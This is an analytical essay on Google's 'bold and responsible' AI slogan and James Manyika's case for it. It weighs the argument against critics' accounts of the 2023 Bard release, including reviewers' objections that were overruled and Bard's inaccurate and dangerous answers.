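# Google's "bold and responsible" approach to AI and James Manyika's case for it

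## The January 2023 letter and the origin of the phrase

Google has described its approach to artificial intelligence (AI) as "bold and responsible" since January 2023, meaning that it will pursue large benefits from AI while limiting the harms. James Manyika, the senior vice president who oversees research, technology and society at Google, has been one of the phrase's main advocates. Critics dispute whether Google lowered its standards to release products faster, and whether it kept its written commitments. Both disputes go back to a letter and a longer paper by Manyika, Dean and colleagues, *Why we focus on AI (and to what end)*, dated January 16, 2023.

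### James Manyika

Manyika grew up in Rhodesia, the white-ruled state that became Zimbabwe in 1980. He was introduced to AI as an engineering student at the University of Zimbabwe, when he met a graduate student from Toronto who worked on it. He went to Oxford on a Rhodes scholarship and took a doctorate in AI and robotics, with a thesis on using AI to manage input from a vehicle's different sensors. Manyika traces his wariness about technology to his childhood, according to De Vynck's August 2023 profile of him in The Washington Post. He mentioned facial recognition and asked what Rhodesia's government could have done with it.

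After working at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Manyika joined the consultancy McKinsey. He spent more than 25 years there, 13 of them running its research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, according to the Broad Institute's short biography, *James Manyika*. Google then hired him as its first senior vice president of technology and society, reporting directly to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet. His job was to study how technology affects society and help shape the company's views on AI, the future of work and sustainability. Engadget's *Google's new senior VP will explore technology's impact on society* noted that Google was then facing antitrust lawsuits, tightening regulation and protests over its treatment of employees, and suggested that Manyika might reduce the chances of a backlash.

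Manyika started at Google in January 2022. On December 5 of that year, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he told a Fortune conference in San Francisco that AI technologies "come with an extraordinary range of risks and challenges". As Robison (2022) reported in *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*, his examples were the effect on labor markets, systems that do not work as expected, and deliberate misuse. He also welcomed regulation, saying that companies have to think about when to use these technologies and how to release them. He did not discuss Google's past troubles, such as the 2018 employee protests over its military work or the 2020 firing of Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its AI ethics team.

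Manyika, the executive who spoke for responsibility, told the audience that day that his job was "not so much to monitor" as to work with Google's teams so that they build useful technology responsibly.

His authority grew in April 2023, when Google merged its Brain research team with DeepMind, the AI company it had bought in 2014. Pichai and Demis Hassabis, the head of the merged unit, told employees in *Google DeepMind* that the rest of Google Research, including its work on responsible AI, would now report to Manyika. Hassabis would lead the development of Google's most capable general AI systems. Manyika has taken on more responsibilities since then, and in 2026 the company's web page *James Manyika* gives his title as senior vice president of "Research, Labs, Technology & Society". The 2023 division of labor still matters for reading him, because he makes the public case for how Google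 releases AI while another part of the company has been in charge of building its strongest models.

### Where the phrase came from

The letter came out six weeks after the Fortune conference. It was signed by Manyika, Pichai, Hassabis, Jeff Dean and Marian Croak. Dean was a leader of Google's AI research and became the company's chief scientist that April, and Croak was its vice president of responsible AI. De Vynck writes that the phrase "bold and responsible" grew out of months of discussion among a small group of executives, including all five signatories, and first appeared in a blog post that January. By the summer, executives were using it in interviews on AI, and it was appearing in Google's quarterly financial reports. De Vynck calls it a replacement of sorts for "don't be evil", the motto that Google removed from the preamble to its code of conduct in 2018.

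The editor's note at the top of Google's blog post *Why we focus on AI (and to what end)* describes a "focus on being bold and responsible" both in developing AI and in bringing it to users. The letter below the note uses only the adverbs, saying that Google is developing and delivering its innovations "boldly and responsibly". Neither text defines the phrase. The longer paper devotes a part to responsible AI but uses "bold" only in passing, as in the company's "bold ambitions in climate and sustainability". Manyika later had to supply a meaning for "bold".

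Observers at the time paid more attention to the letter's timing than to its contents. The Decoder's *Google's top management takes position on AI progress* found no new insights in it, but noted that OpenAI released products early and improved them with user feedback, while Google had been reluctant to give the public direct access to its AI. On this reading, the letter was meant to explain why Google had no answer to ChatGPT yet, and perhaps also to calm investors, amid reports of alarm inside the company. This is a guess about motive, but the letter gives it some support, since it explains Google's caution and then ends by mentioning "some new innovative experiences" that Google was preparing to share.

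Two of the five have since changed jobs. In August 2026 Dean left to cofound a research company, and Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

### The five parts of the paper

The paper opens with reasons for developing AI. Manyika and colleagues call it a "foundational and transformational technology" that can help people make decisions, speed up science, and assist with public health crises and climate change. They add that it can help identify and reduce social bias, and point out that AI already runs inside Google Search, Maps and Photos, which billions of people were using well before chatbots became popular.

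The section headed "To what end?" is the letter's longest list of achievements and plans, and it contains whatever concrete meaning "bold" had in January 2023. Google planned to advance the state of the art, build AI into products, work with others on social problems and use AI to improve its own operations. The examples range from the transformer, the network design that underlies today's chatbots, to flood forecasts in more than 20 countries. One project was a speech model that could handle 400 languages, and Google committed to building a model for the 1,000 most widely spoken. The signatories briefly mention money, as the "sustaining value" that lets the company keep investing. They do not discuss how AI might affect Google's search business, an omission The Decoder noticed.

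Then come the risks. The signatories describe AI as an early-stage technology whose uses may have unforeseen consequences, and list nine ways in which harm can arise:

- AI does not perform as intended, for example in safety, quality or accuracy.
- It relies on data that someone has used inappropriately or irresponsibly.
- A developer deploys it unsafely, for example too early.
- Developers or users misapply it or put it to harmful uses.
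- It creates or amplifies social bias, such as discrimination.
- It creates or worsens cybersecurity risks.
- It spreads false or ungrounded information.
- It gives the impression of abilities it lacks, as when people read human traits into a chatbot.
- It creates or worsens inequality and other economic harm, including in labor markets.

The list includes all three of Manyika's examples from December but omits loss of human control over AI. The closest item is the first, on AI that does not perform as intended, but its examples are safety, quality and accuracy, which are ordinary concerns for a company shipping a product. The omission is odd because Manyika signed a one-sentence public statement shortly after Google's developer conference in May 2023 that ranked the "risk of extinction" from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as De Vynck reports. He was still making the point in October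 2026. *We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes him as saying that any risk of an existential crisis is something "you have to take seriously". The January 2023 list is therefore better read as a record of the risks that five senior executives were willing to put in a company document than as a full account of Manyika's concerns.

The fourth part sets out how Google intends to be responsible, and here the paper rests on the AI Principles, the public rules for its AI work that the company first published in 2018. As they stood before Google rewrote them in February 2025, Google's *AI Principles* combined objectives for AI applications, the first of which was "Be socially beneficial", with a commitment to name areas of application that the company would not pursue. Manyika and colleagues say that Google applies the principles in practice, from the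 choice of research topics to finished products. They describe a set of working habits to go with them:

- adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail
- regular reviews of research and applications
- advice from social scientists and ethicists
- monitoring of systems after release

They also name some of the groups responsible, including the Responsible Innovation team, which checked products against the AI Principles, and the Advanced Technology Review Council. They cite Google's "differentiated and careful approach" to providing access to LaMDA and PaLM, its large language models of the period, as evidence of care.

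In the last part, the signatories call for collective effort. They write, "We don't have all the answers," and list nine areas in which companies, governments, academics and users should work together. These include privacy, security, accountability mechanisms and regulation that encourages innovation while preventing misuse. The goals are hard to object to, but it is also hard to hold anyone to them because none comes with a deadline, a threshold or an institution that could stop a release.

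### Three statements that bind Google

Most of the paper is too general to test, but three of its statements are specific enough for a later reader to compare with what Google did. Their exact wording therefore matters, and Google has altered the file since 2023. In the PDF edition of Google's *Why we focus on AI (and to what end)*, a link in the part on responsible AI leads to a report Google published in February 2025, two years after the date of the letter. The Korean edition, Manyika, Dean and colleagues' *Google이 AI에 주력하는 이유와 목적*, has Google's 2022 progress report in the same place, so it probably preserves an older version of the text. It contains all three statements. They also read the same in the PDF and the web version, with only trivial differences (one mentions robotics and the other does not). The Decoder listed the same nine risks when the paper came out. Google seems to have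 updated the link without changing these commitments.

The first statement is the item on unsafe deployment. Google's examples are releasing AI "too early or with insufficient testing". Anyone who later accused the company of rushing Bard, the chatbot it released two months after the letter, could cite Google's own standard. The paper does not define "too early", state which tests a system must pass, or say who outside the company would see the results.

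Model cards are a partial remedy, and the signatories call Google a pioneer of them. A model card is a document that a developer publishes to explain how it built and tested an AI model and what the model's limits are. Outsiders cannot watch the testing, but they can form a view of whether the developer did enough before release if the card comes out with the model and describes the tests in some detail. Otherwise, they have to take the developer's word.

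The second statement is about priorities. According to Manyika and colleagues, the AI Principles of 2018 put "beneficial use, users, safety, and avoidance of harms above business considerations". This is a strong claim because it rules out accepting a little more harm for a lot more revenue, which a company that merely weighed the two could do. Dean, one of the signatories, has since left Google. According to Nolan, he told the New York Times that working outside a public company gives his new team room for decisions that are not necessarily in its purest financial interest. His remark shows that he thinks a public company's finances limit what its researchers can choose to do. It does not show that Google broke its ranking, since he was talking about the new venture and not about the AI Principles.

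In the third statement, which closes the part on responsible AI, Manyika and colleagues say they want to use methods that "help shape but don't slow down innovation" that benefits people and society.

Suppose Google has a chatbot nearly ready and a rival already has one on the market. Reviewers at Google's internal launch review, which decides whether a product can be released, find that the chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, and they want two more months of testing. The commercial cost of waiting is a business consideration, so they should get the two months under the ranking in the AI Principles. But the delay would conflict with the aim that responsible AI work should not slow innovation.

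One way to soften the clash is to note that the aim covers only innovation "that can benefit people and society", so it doesn't justify rushing a harmful product. But almost any product can benefit someone, and the reviewers are still trying to find out whether this one does more good than harm. A better defense is that safety work need not cause delay if reviewers are involved in the design from the start. That is sensible engineering and probably covers many cases, but not problems that testers discover in the last week. Delay can also deprive users of a product that would have helped them, and then the choice is no longer simply between safety and Google's revenue. The signatories could fairly have argued this but did not, and the paper has no rule for who decides when a review finds a fault in something the company wants to launch.

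## Manyika's case that being bold requires being responsible

Manyika explained the phrase more fully in May 2023 at Google's annual developer conference, where his job was to discuss AI's downsides. His May 10 post, *Being bold on AI means being responsible from the start* (2023), defines the approach as getting the most good for society out of AI while "addressing the challenges". He concedes a "natural tension" between the two aims but thinks Google can "embrace that tension productively". His central claim is that a company can stay "truly bold" over the long run only if it has been "responsible from the start".

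Manyika thinks that over a long enough period there is no trade-off between ambition and safety, because a careless company ends up achieving less. This is a stronger claim than saying a company should balance the two, which assumes it can get more of one by giving up some of the other.

Most of the post is a list of what Google counts as bold. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted the shapes of 200 million proteins, nearly all those cataloged by science. Google was also tracking wildfires in real time and had announced Med-PaLM, a language model that might help clinicians. The responsible measures are more technical. Google was adding a tool to Search that shows where an image has appeared before, and was using language models to automate adversarial testing so that human experts could focus on harder cases. It had also trained a classifier that recognized synthetic audio with nearly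 99% accuracy, but only audio from Google's own AudioLM model.

In an interview that summer, Manyika told De Vynck that being bold "doesn't mean hurry up". He went on: "Bold to me means: Benefit everybody. Do the useful things." This definition removes much of the tension, since a company can be ambitious about what it builds and patient about when it releases it. The tension remains when a useful tool is also dangerous, and the post gives one example.

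### Universal Translator

Universal Translator is an experimental video dubbing service that translates an expert's recorded speech, keeps the speaker's voice and matches the lip movements to the new words. A student in Lima could follow an English lecture as if the lecturer spoke Spanish, but a forger could also make a politician appear to say something she never said. Google built in guardrails against misuse and gave access only to authorized partners, accepting that fewer people would learn from the tool in exchange for fewer forgeries.

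Google did hold something back here, but the decision was easy because it was obvious how a forger would use the service, and Google's business did not depend on an experiment. Limiting access to a list of partners also does not work well for a chatbot that a company wants everyone to use.

### The argument in steps

Manyika does not explain why carelessness would defeat ambition in the long run. The steps below are a reconstruction from the post and his later remarks, and the wording is not his:

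1. AI does the most good when very many people use it, including in medicine, education and other areas where mistakes are serious.
2. People will use it that way, and governments will let them, only while they trust the technology and the companies behind it.
3. Harmful releases destroy that trust, and a company cannot quickly win it back.
4. A company that wants the largest benefits should therefore take care to avoid harmful releases, even when this costs it time.

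Google's executives have often linked AI's benefits to trust. Manyika (2024), in *Google’s SVP of research, technology and society*, wrote that realizing those benefits would require governing AI "in ways that build trust". Pichai (2026), in *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*, wrote more bluntly that "trust is the bedrock of adoption".

Public opinion can get in the way of AI companies. By May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed the construction of data centers in their communities, according to Casey Newton's Platformer interview *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*. Manyika told Newton that people in the AI field were putting the technology's benefits at risk by "scaring everybody" with talk of wiping out half of all jobs. But Newton traced much of the fear to the lack of help for people who lose their work, rather than to faulty products. This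 opposition therefore supports the need for trust better than the claim about harmful releases.

Some evidence also counts against that claim. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whom Google had fired, told De Vynck in 2023 that the company had lost "a lot of the benefit of the doubt". Three years later, Google's chatbot Gemini had 900 million monthly users, according to Platformer. Google may have been careful enough to keep the public's trust, or a company may be able to lose researchers' trust without losing many customers.

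The argument's best feature is that it does not depend on Google being virtuous. A shareholder who cares only about profits over the next 20 years could accept every step. For the same reason, the argument justifies care only to the extent that carelessness would make people trust the company less.

### Where the argument is weak

The argument works well when a harm is visible and people can trace it to the company. If a forged speech made with Google's dubbing tool swung an election, Google would lose far more than it could have gained by releasing the tool to everyone.

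The argument works less well when the harm falls on people who are not Google's customers. In Marketplace's *A search for the right balance in building out AI* (2023), published five days after the post, Meghan McCarty Carino asked Manyika about massive job losses and a breakdown of social trust. He replied that dealing with them "has to be a collective effort" involving Google, other employers and governments. That is probably true, but it also means that Google's interest in its own reputation will not solve these problems, since a clerk who loses her job to software may never learn which company's model replaced her.

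Some harms also appear late. Manyika told Marketplace that Google would "course correct as we go", learning from users and their feedback. This suits a chatbot that makes up facts, because users notice the mistakes and engineers can fix them, but not a harm that takes ten years to appear. By then the company will have profited from the product, and the managers who approved it may have moved on.

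Competition is a harder problem. McCarty Carino asked whether a race with Microsoft and OpenAI was conducive to responsibility. Manyika replied, "I don't know about race," and said Google was "proceeding at our pace". He said half the world thinks Google is too slow and the other half thinks it is too fast, and he saw a "healthy tension" in that. But a company could attract both complaints at almost any speed, so they do not show that Google's speed is right.

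Google might wait six months for safety tests while a rival signs up 500 million people, who then see no reason to switch. Google's product may deserve more trust, but it would do less good because fewer people would use it. Long-run ambition would then be a reason to hurry, and Manyika's argument would no longer show that being bold requires being responsible.

Regulation would fix much of this. If the law made every developer run the same tests, Google would not lose customers by running them. Manyika said in December 2024 at Chatham House, the London policy institute, that AI is "too important not to regulate" and "not to regulate well". Tamara Kneese of Data & Society, a nonprofit that studies the effects of AI, complained to De Vynck in 2023 that big tech companies call for regulation while "quickly shipping products with little to no oversight". Manyika and Kneese could both be right,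 since a company can sincerely want rules that bind everyone and still be unwilling to go first. Until those rules exist, Google can still lose customers to faster rivals. When Newton asked about the global governance plan Manyika had helped write at the United Nations, Manyika said, "We haven't made much progress."

### The cost of waiting

Manyika's best reply to people who want Google to move more slowly is that delay can also do harm. When people say that AI is not good enough, he told Platformer, he asks, "compared to what?" He co-chaired the UN advisory body on AI that produced the plan. He told Chatham House that Western members of the body talked about misuse and misapplication, and that members from the Global South insisted on adding "missed use", the harm of not having AI where it would help. His example was tuberculosis. In most of the world, he said, 30 to 40 percent of people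 with the disease go undiagnosed, and Google had been working in Zambia and India on an AI tool that can diagnose it.

That is the right question for a patient with no doctor, but somebody has to take measurements before anyone can answer it. Manyika cited a year-long study of breast cancer detection with more than 200,000 patients of Britain's National Health Service, which found that AI-assisted screening was more accurate and could detect cancer earlier. Google can make that comparison because researchers spent a year on it. A company that launches a general-purpose chatbot has no similar evidence for most of what people will do with it. Missed use also matters much less when the people waiting already have a good doctor or can use a rival's chatbot.

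### "It just sounds like a slogan"

Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Sydney who had been a visiting researcher at Google the year before, told De Vynck that the phrase "just sounds like a slogan" and asked, "What does it mean honestly?" Futurism's *Bad things could happen* repeated her remark and complained of "meaningless talking points".

She is mostly right. The phrase rules out keeping AI in the laboratory forever and releasing a model with no tests at all, but few large companies would do either. It fits any decision between those extremes, since Google can describe an early release as bold and a delayed one as responsible. The May 2023 post includes no rule for deciding which aim takes priority when the two conflict.

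The January 2023 letter was firmer, because it put avoiding harm above business considerations. In May, Manyika instead weighed responsibility against being "bold", which now meant benefiting society. A large benefit can justify some harm, as when people accept risky surgery, whereas the letter's ranking did not let revenue justify harm. But almost anyone in a company who wants to launch a product for commercial reasons can also describe the people it will help.

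The slogan doesn't show what Google will do in hard cases, so anyone who wants to know has to look at the company's rules and conduct. A defender could fairly reply that nobody expects three words to settle such cases, and that Google has the AI Principles and its launch reviews for that purpose.

### Extinction risk

The extinction statement that Manyika signed soon afterward was a much graver warning than anything in his post, which focused on bias, misinformation and misuse. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated May 30, names Hassabis as another signatory. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Manyika under his Google title.

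The argument from trust relies on people punishing a company for a bad release, so it doesn't apply to extinction, which would leave nobody to punish the company or correct course. Manyika therefore needs another reason for care, and he offered one at Chatham House when the moderator, Gillian Tett, relayed a question about keeping AI under control. He said he did not think the world was "anywhere close" to losing control, but that even a 0.0001% chance would be reason to "take the precautionary principle" and work on the problem now.

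People often invoke that principle to hold a technology back until its makers show it is safe. Manyika used it to call for research while development continues. He did not say how large the chance would have to be before developers should stop.

### What "responsible" meant by 2026

In February 2026 Pichai built a speech around the words "bold" and "responsible" at the AI Impact Summit, a meeting of world leaders in New Delhi. In the part on responsibility, he talked about giving everyone access to AI by investing in computing infrastructure and connectivity, and about training workers as AI changes their jobs. He ended that part with trust, using the example of SynthID, a tool that helps journalists and fact checkers verify whether content is authentic. He did not mention testing models before release or holding any of them back. He later mentioned "key risks" as something for governments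 to address.

In 2023 Manyika had said that "bold" meant "benefit everybody". Pichai was now using "responsible" to mean much the same thing, wide access. Access matters, and Manyika has his own reasons to care about it. At Chatham House he mentioned his childhood in Zimbabwe and recalled that COVID vaccines reached some places and not others. But access seldom conflicts with a company's ambition, because a company that wants more users also wants more people to be able to use its products. If responsibility is mainly access and training, the "natural tension" largely disappears, and "responsible" adds little to "bold".

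The speech shows which parts of responsibility Google's chief executive chose to stress, but one speech to governments is weak evidence of company policy. Google still had rules for testing its models and published a progress report on responsible AI in 2026. Manyika stressed similar themes that September. The summary of his *Building AI to accelerate science and improve lives* (2026) begins, "The true measure of AI is who it helps." A week later he said that the Global South was "a little bit more optimistic" about AI than the West, according to Capelouto's *Global South more optimistic about AI than the US, Google exec says* (2026).

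He was tougher in a Bloomberg interview that Kanchwala reported in October. "Capability development should not outrun our ability to manage risks and complexities," he said. The slogan leaves open what Google should do if its models improve faster than its researchers learn to manage the risks. Taken literally, Manyika's statement means that Google would have to slow down, however useful the models were. But somebody would have to measure both the models' progress and Google's ability to manage the risks, and have the authority to act on the result. Manyika named no capability, test result or level of risk at which Google would stop in the remarks that Kanchwala quotes, at Chatham House or in the published Platformer interview.

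Kanchwala also quotes him as saying that the industry's real contest is "a race to get it right". Manyika had expressed the idea before Google adopted its slogan, in a 2022 essay titled *Getting AI Right*, but in May 2023 he had resisted the word "race". Getting it right is a better goal than being first, but companies pursuing it still compete, and the one that spends longest on testing can still lose customers. A firmer commitment would specify a dangerous ability in advance and how to test for it, and would require the company to hold back any model with that ability until it can manage the danger. Google's nearest equivalent is the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's rules for testing its strongest models for severe risks.

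## Critics on speed: the release of Bard in 2023

Google had no such framework when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. It had the AI Principles and internal reviewers, and it usually kept its strongest language models from the public. Fortune (2023) reported that Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google research executive, had explained this practice to the Associated Press about four weeks before ChatGPT's release, saying that letting people "produce stuff en masse without any controls" would not be responsible "at this stage". Google released Bard less than five months after that interview.

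Critics say that ChatGPT's success made Google accept risks it had previously refused. A slide presentation, a recording and remarks by Google executives support much of this criticism, but the most damaging details about Bard come from anonymous sources.

### The code red

After ChatGPT came out, Google's leaders first faced complaints from their own staff that the company had been too slow. At a company meeting in early December, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it already had LaMDA. Dean replied that Google ran more "reputational risk" than a start-up and was moving "more conservatively", according to a CNBC report that Newsio (2022) republished. He said the technology was not ready for a broad release because it "can make stuff up". Pichai added that "we need to be bold and responsible so we have to balance that".

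Google's chief executive therefore used the phrase a month before the blog post where De Vynck says it first appeared. He was speaking to employees who feared that Google was falling behind, and he spoke only of balancing boldness and responsibility, a weaker claim than Manyika's later one.

That same month, Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red". Pichai disputed this in an interview with Newton and Roose (2023), *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT*. "I did not issue a code red," he said, though he conceded that others had probably sent emails using the words. He also said he was asking teams to "move with urgency", so the disagreement is about the label and who used it.

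A slide presentation that The New York Times reviewed is better evidence of a change in standards. The newspaper described it on January 20, 2023, four days after the date of the letter, in a report that Deccan Herald reprinted. Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year. For a demonstration of a search engine with chatbot features, it prioritized accurate facts, safety and getting rid of misinformation. Other products had what the newspaper called a "lower bar". In those, Google would try to curb hate, toxicity, danger and misinformation, for example by blocking certain words, rather than prevent them. Google named copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks. Antitrust is a legal danger to Google and is not among the nine harms in the letter.

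According to the newspaper, Google also used the slides to describe a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". As a competitor he was not neutral, but it is hard to read the word another way. Google's spokesperson, Lily Lin, did not dispute the slides in the statement the newspaper printed. She said Google was still testing its AI internally to make sure it was "helpful and safe".

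Newton asked Pichai whether safety checks still applied in the Green Lane. Pichai said that Google was removing bottlenecks, as a big company must, and that its commitment to safety was "unwavering". Google can speed up reviews without lowering its standards, for example by shortening a three-week wait for a review that takes two days. But Pichai did not address whether Google had also decided to accept more risk.

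*In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* describes a recording of Jen Gennai, the director of Google's Responsible Innovation team, telling her staff about a meeting of the Advanced Technology Review Council. The article is Communications Today's reprint of a New York Times investigation from April 2023. The January letter names the council among Google's safeguards. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the council that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI. Gennai recalled Walker's message as "This is the company priority" and "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." He asked for AI projects to go faster, and some of the executives said they would maintain safety standards. The recording is stronger evidence of what Gennai told her staff than of Walker's exact words, which she was repeating from memory.

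### From announcement to release

Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023, in *An important next step on our AI journey*, which includes a section headed "Bold and responsible". The next day, Microsoft was due to present a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Bard then gave a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope in a public demonstration, and Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value.

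Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice president in charge of Search, later testified at the company's antitrust trial that it had not rushed Bard out because of Microsoft. "I don't think you can make that conclusion," she said. Danny Goodwin disputed this in Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?*, pointing out that Microsoft had sent out invitations on February 2 and that Google had no product to share when it announced Bard four days later. The dates make Goodwin's account of the announcement more plausible than Reid's. They are weaker evidence that Google rushed its testing, since it waited another six weeks before opening Bard to some of the public on March 21.

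Google called Bard an experiment when it released the chatbot. The company's *Try Bard and share your feedback* mentions the AI Principles, human feedback and guardrails such as a cap on the number of exchanges in one conversation. Google also put a button below the chat box so that users could check the answers with its search engine.

### The reviewers' objections

In April 2023, Bloomberg published the fullest account of what happened inside Google, drawing on 18 current and former workers and internal documents. Insurance Journal reprinted it in full as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

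Google had asked employees to try Bard before the release, and Bloomberg cited screenshots of their discussion. One employee called Bard "a pathological liar". Another wrote that Bard's advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third said its answers on scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw the note, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

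These messages show that Google's staff knew about serious faults weeks before the release. Google may have fixed some of them by March 21, since companies run such tests to find and fix problems, but the messages do not show how many remained. Not all 7,000 readers endorsed the plea.

Gennai had already told her team in December that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored products in several categories to measure whether they were ready for release. Child safety still required 100 percent, but she said that on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something". Bloomberg quoted her directly but did not say whether the quote came from a recording, a document or someone's memory. It also did not report Bard's scores or how Google calculated them, so a score of 85 percent does not necessarily mean that 15 percent of answers were biased. The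 remark does show a senior reviewer preparing her team for a lower threshold on fairness while keeping the strictest one for child safety. Ranking harms this way is reasonable, but Gennai's stated reason was the need to release products faster, and the January letter had promised to put avoiding harm above business considerations.

The most serious charge concerns the risk evaluation of March 2023. Two people told The New York Times that two of Gennai's reviewers thought Bard was not ready and recommended blocking its release. According to the same two people, Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Bloomberg's sources also said she overruled the evaluation. The two outlets may have spoken to the same people, so their reports do not necessarily confirm each other.

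In response, Gennai told The New York Times that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She said that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to give a view on whether to proceed. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

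Gennai confirmed that she changed the document and that people above the reviewers made the decision. She disputed that she had made Bard look safer than the reviewers thought it was. Only a comparison of the two versions of the evaluation could settle this, and neither newspaper printed them. Her statements do not show whether the senior leaders knew that two reviewers had advised against the release.

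Gennai's point about experiments is troubling even if her account is entirely accurate. Reviewers' advice to wait would be especially useful for a product that its makers do not yet understand well, but by her account, calling the product an "experiment" meant that this advice was no longer theirs to give.

### What the critics argue

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google manager who became president of the Signal Foundation, told Bloomberg that ethics will not work unless it takes "precedence over profit and growth". Google's executives had endorsed nearly the same ranking in January, but her complaint is that reviewers had no power to enforce it. Workers told Bloomberg that safety staff had been told not to get in the way of generative AI tools or try to kill them. Two employees said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except at Google Cloud and in sensitive areas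 such as biometrics and children.

These claims come from unnamed workers. Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel responded that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that applied its principles. The responsible AI team had lost at least three members in January, including its head of governance and programs. Google and Alphabet were cutting about 12,000 jobs at the time, so the losses do not prove that management singled the team out.

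Tamara Kneese made a more direct accusation, telling De Vynck that Google's AI products, "including Bard, are already causing harm". A Washington Post investigation had found that several chatbots, including Bard, gave dangerous weight-loss advice, ranging from very low-calorie diets to cigarettes and tapeworms. Bard also invented facts. In an essay on economics for CBS News' *The AI revolution*, it cited five books that did not exist. These cases show that Bard could mislead people about health and other facts after Google's reviews, but they include no identified person who followed the advice and was hurt.

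Margaret Mitchell objected to the word "experiment". In SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* she called it "a PR trick" that lets large companies reach millions of customers while avoiding accountability. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive the shortcomings of products labelled experiments.

Mitchell and Timnit Gebru led Google's ethical AI team until Google pushed them out, Gebru in December 2020 and Mitchell in February 2021. In 2020 Google had blocked them from publishing a paper that warned of abusive and discriminatory output from large language models. Gebru left after she criticized Google's diversity efforts. Google accused Mitchell of violating its code of conduct after she saved work emails to a personal account. More than a dozen current and former employees described the departures to Bloomberg as a turning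 point. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher who later joined Gebru's institute, said it was "a scary time" for the people who remained, because their job was to say when a product was not ready for the public.

Mitchell's history is a reason to check her claim, which holds up fairly well. Less than eight weeks after the release, Manyika said in Marketplace's *Google’s “bold and responsible” approach to AI* (2023) that Google was taking Bard to 180 countries. By August it was available in 40 languages, and Google still called it an experiment. Apart from the warning to customers, an experiment of that size is hard to distinguish from an ordinary product launch.

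### Google's defense

Manyika answered the charge of haste by saying that Google had deliberately used a weaker model. He told De Vynck that Bard ran on an older model that had gone through more training and tweaking, when Google could have used a more powerful but unproven one. Pichai had said the same to Newton and Roose in March, telling them that Bard used a small version of LaMDA and that Google had entered "a souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars.

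This was real restraint, because Google accepted lukewarm reviews as a result, but it was brief. In the same interview Pichai said Google would move Bard to its more capable PaLM models "pretty soon", perhaps by the time the interview came out. In April he said Google was holding back still more advanced versions, which could reason, plan and connect to search by themselves, until it had done more testing and built stronger safety layers. The older model also had its own faults, which employees testing Bard described in their complaints about planes and scuba diving.

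Some people at Google told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. They and the critics are all anonymous, so anonymity is no reason to trust one group over the other. Being safer than competitors is also a weaker standard than the letter's warning against releasing AI too early, which applied whatever other companies did.

Google's most prominent defender was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left the company at the start of May 2023. He told The New York Times that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, which the newspaper contrasted with Google's race against Microsoft. Hinton then denied that he had left in order to criticize Google. He wrote on Twitter that he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google, and that "Google has acted very responsibly",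 DW reported.

Hinton's praise is some evidence in Google's favor, since he had just quit his job to speak freely and was alarmed about AI in general. But it was one sentence about the company as a whole. He did not mention Bard or its review, and his praise does not rebut the specific claims about the March evaluation.

### Too slow and too fast

The critics who thought Google was too slow also had a case. A former employee told Bloomberg that before the code red, Google's engineers found it so hard to get access to the company's best models that they tried out ideas on other companies' models. Gaurav Nemade, who had worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, saw "some positive changes" in the pressure from OpenAI. Pichai declined to call OpenAI reckless and gave an argument for early release that doesn't depend on profit. He said it was reasonable to think that releasing early gives society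 a chance to understand the technology and adapt.

The commercial argument was that the first company to release a product keeps its lead. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email seen by The New York Times that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things that could be fixed later, and that the difference between winning and losing was sometimes a matter of weeks. Later events count against this argument. Goldman (2025) reported that in December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" of his own at OpenAI because of competition from Google's Gemini. By May 2026 the number of Gemini's regular users had more than doubled in a year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026).

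In March 2023, Google was deciding only whether to go ahead with an imminent release that the reviewers wanted to stop. It was already almost four months behind ChatGPT when it overcame their objections. It is hard to believe that another month or two of testing would have lost it the market, though it might not have recovered if it had stayed as cautious as it was in 2022.

Manyika's remark that Google hears both complaints is a poor defense for the same reason. The complaints are mostly about different things. People who called Google slow meant that it took too long to turn research into products, and people who called it hasty meant that it released a product before fixing known faults. Both can be true, but Manyika treated them as opposites that cancel out, with the right pace somewhere between them.

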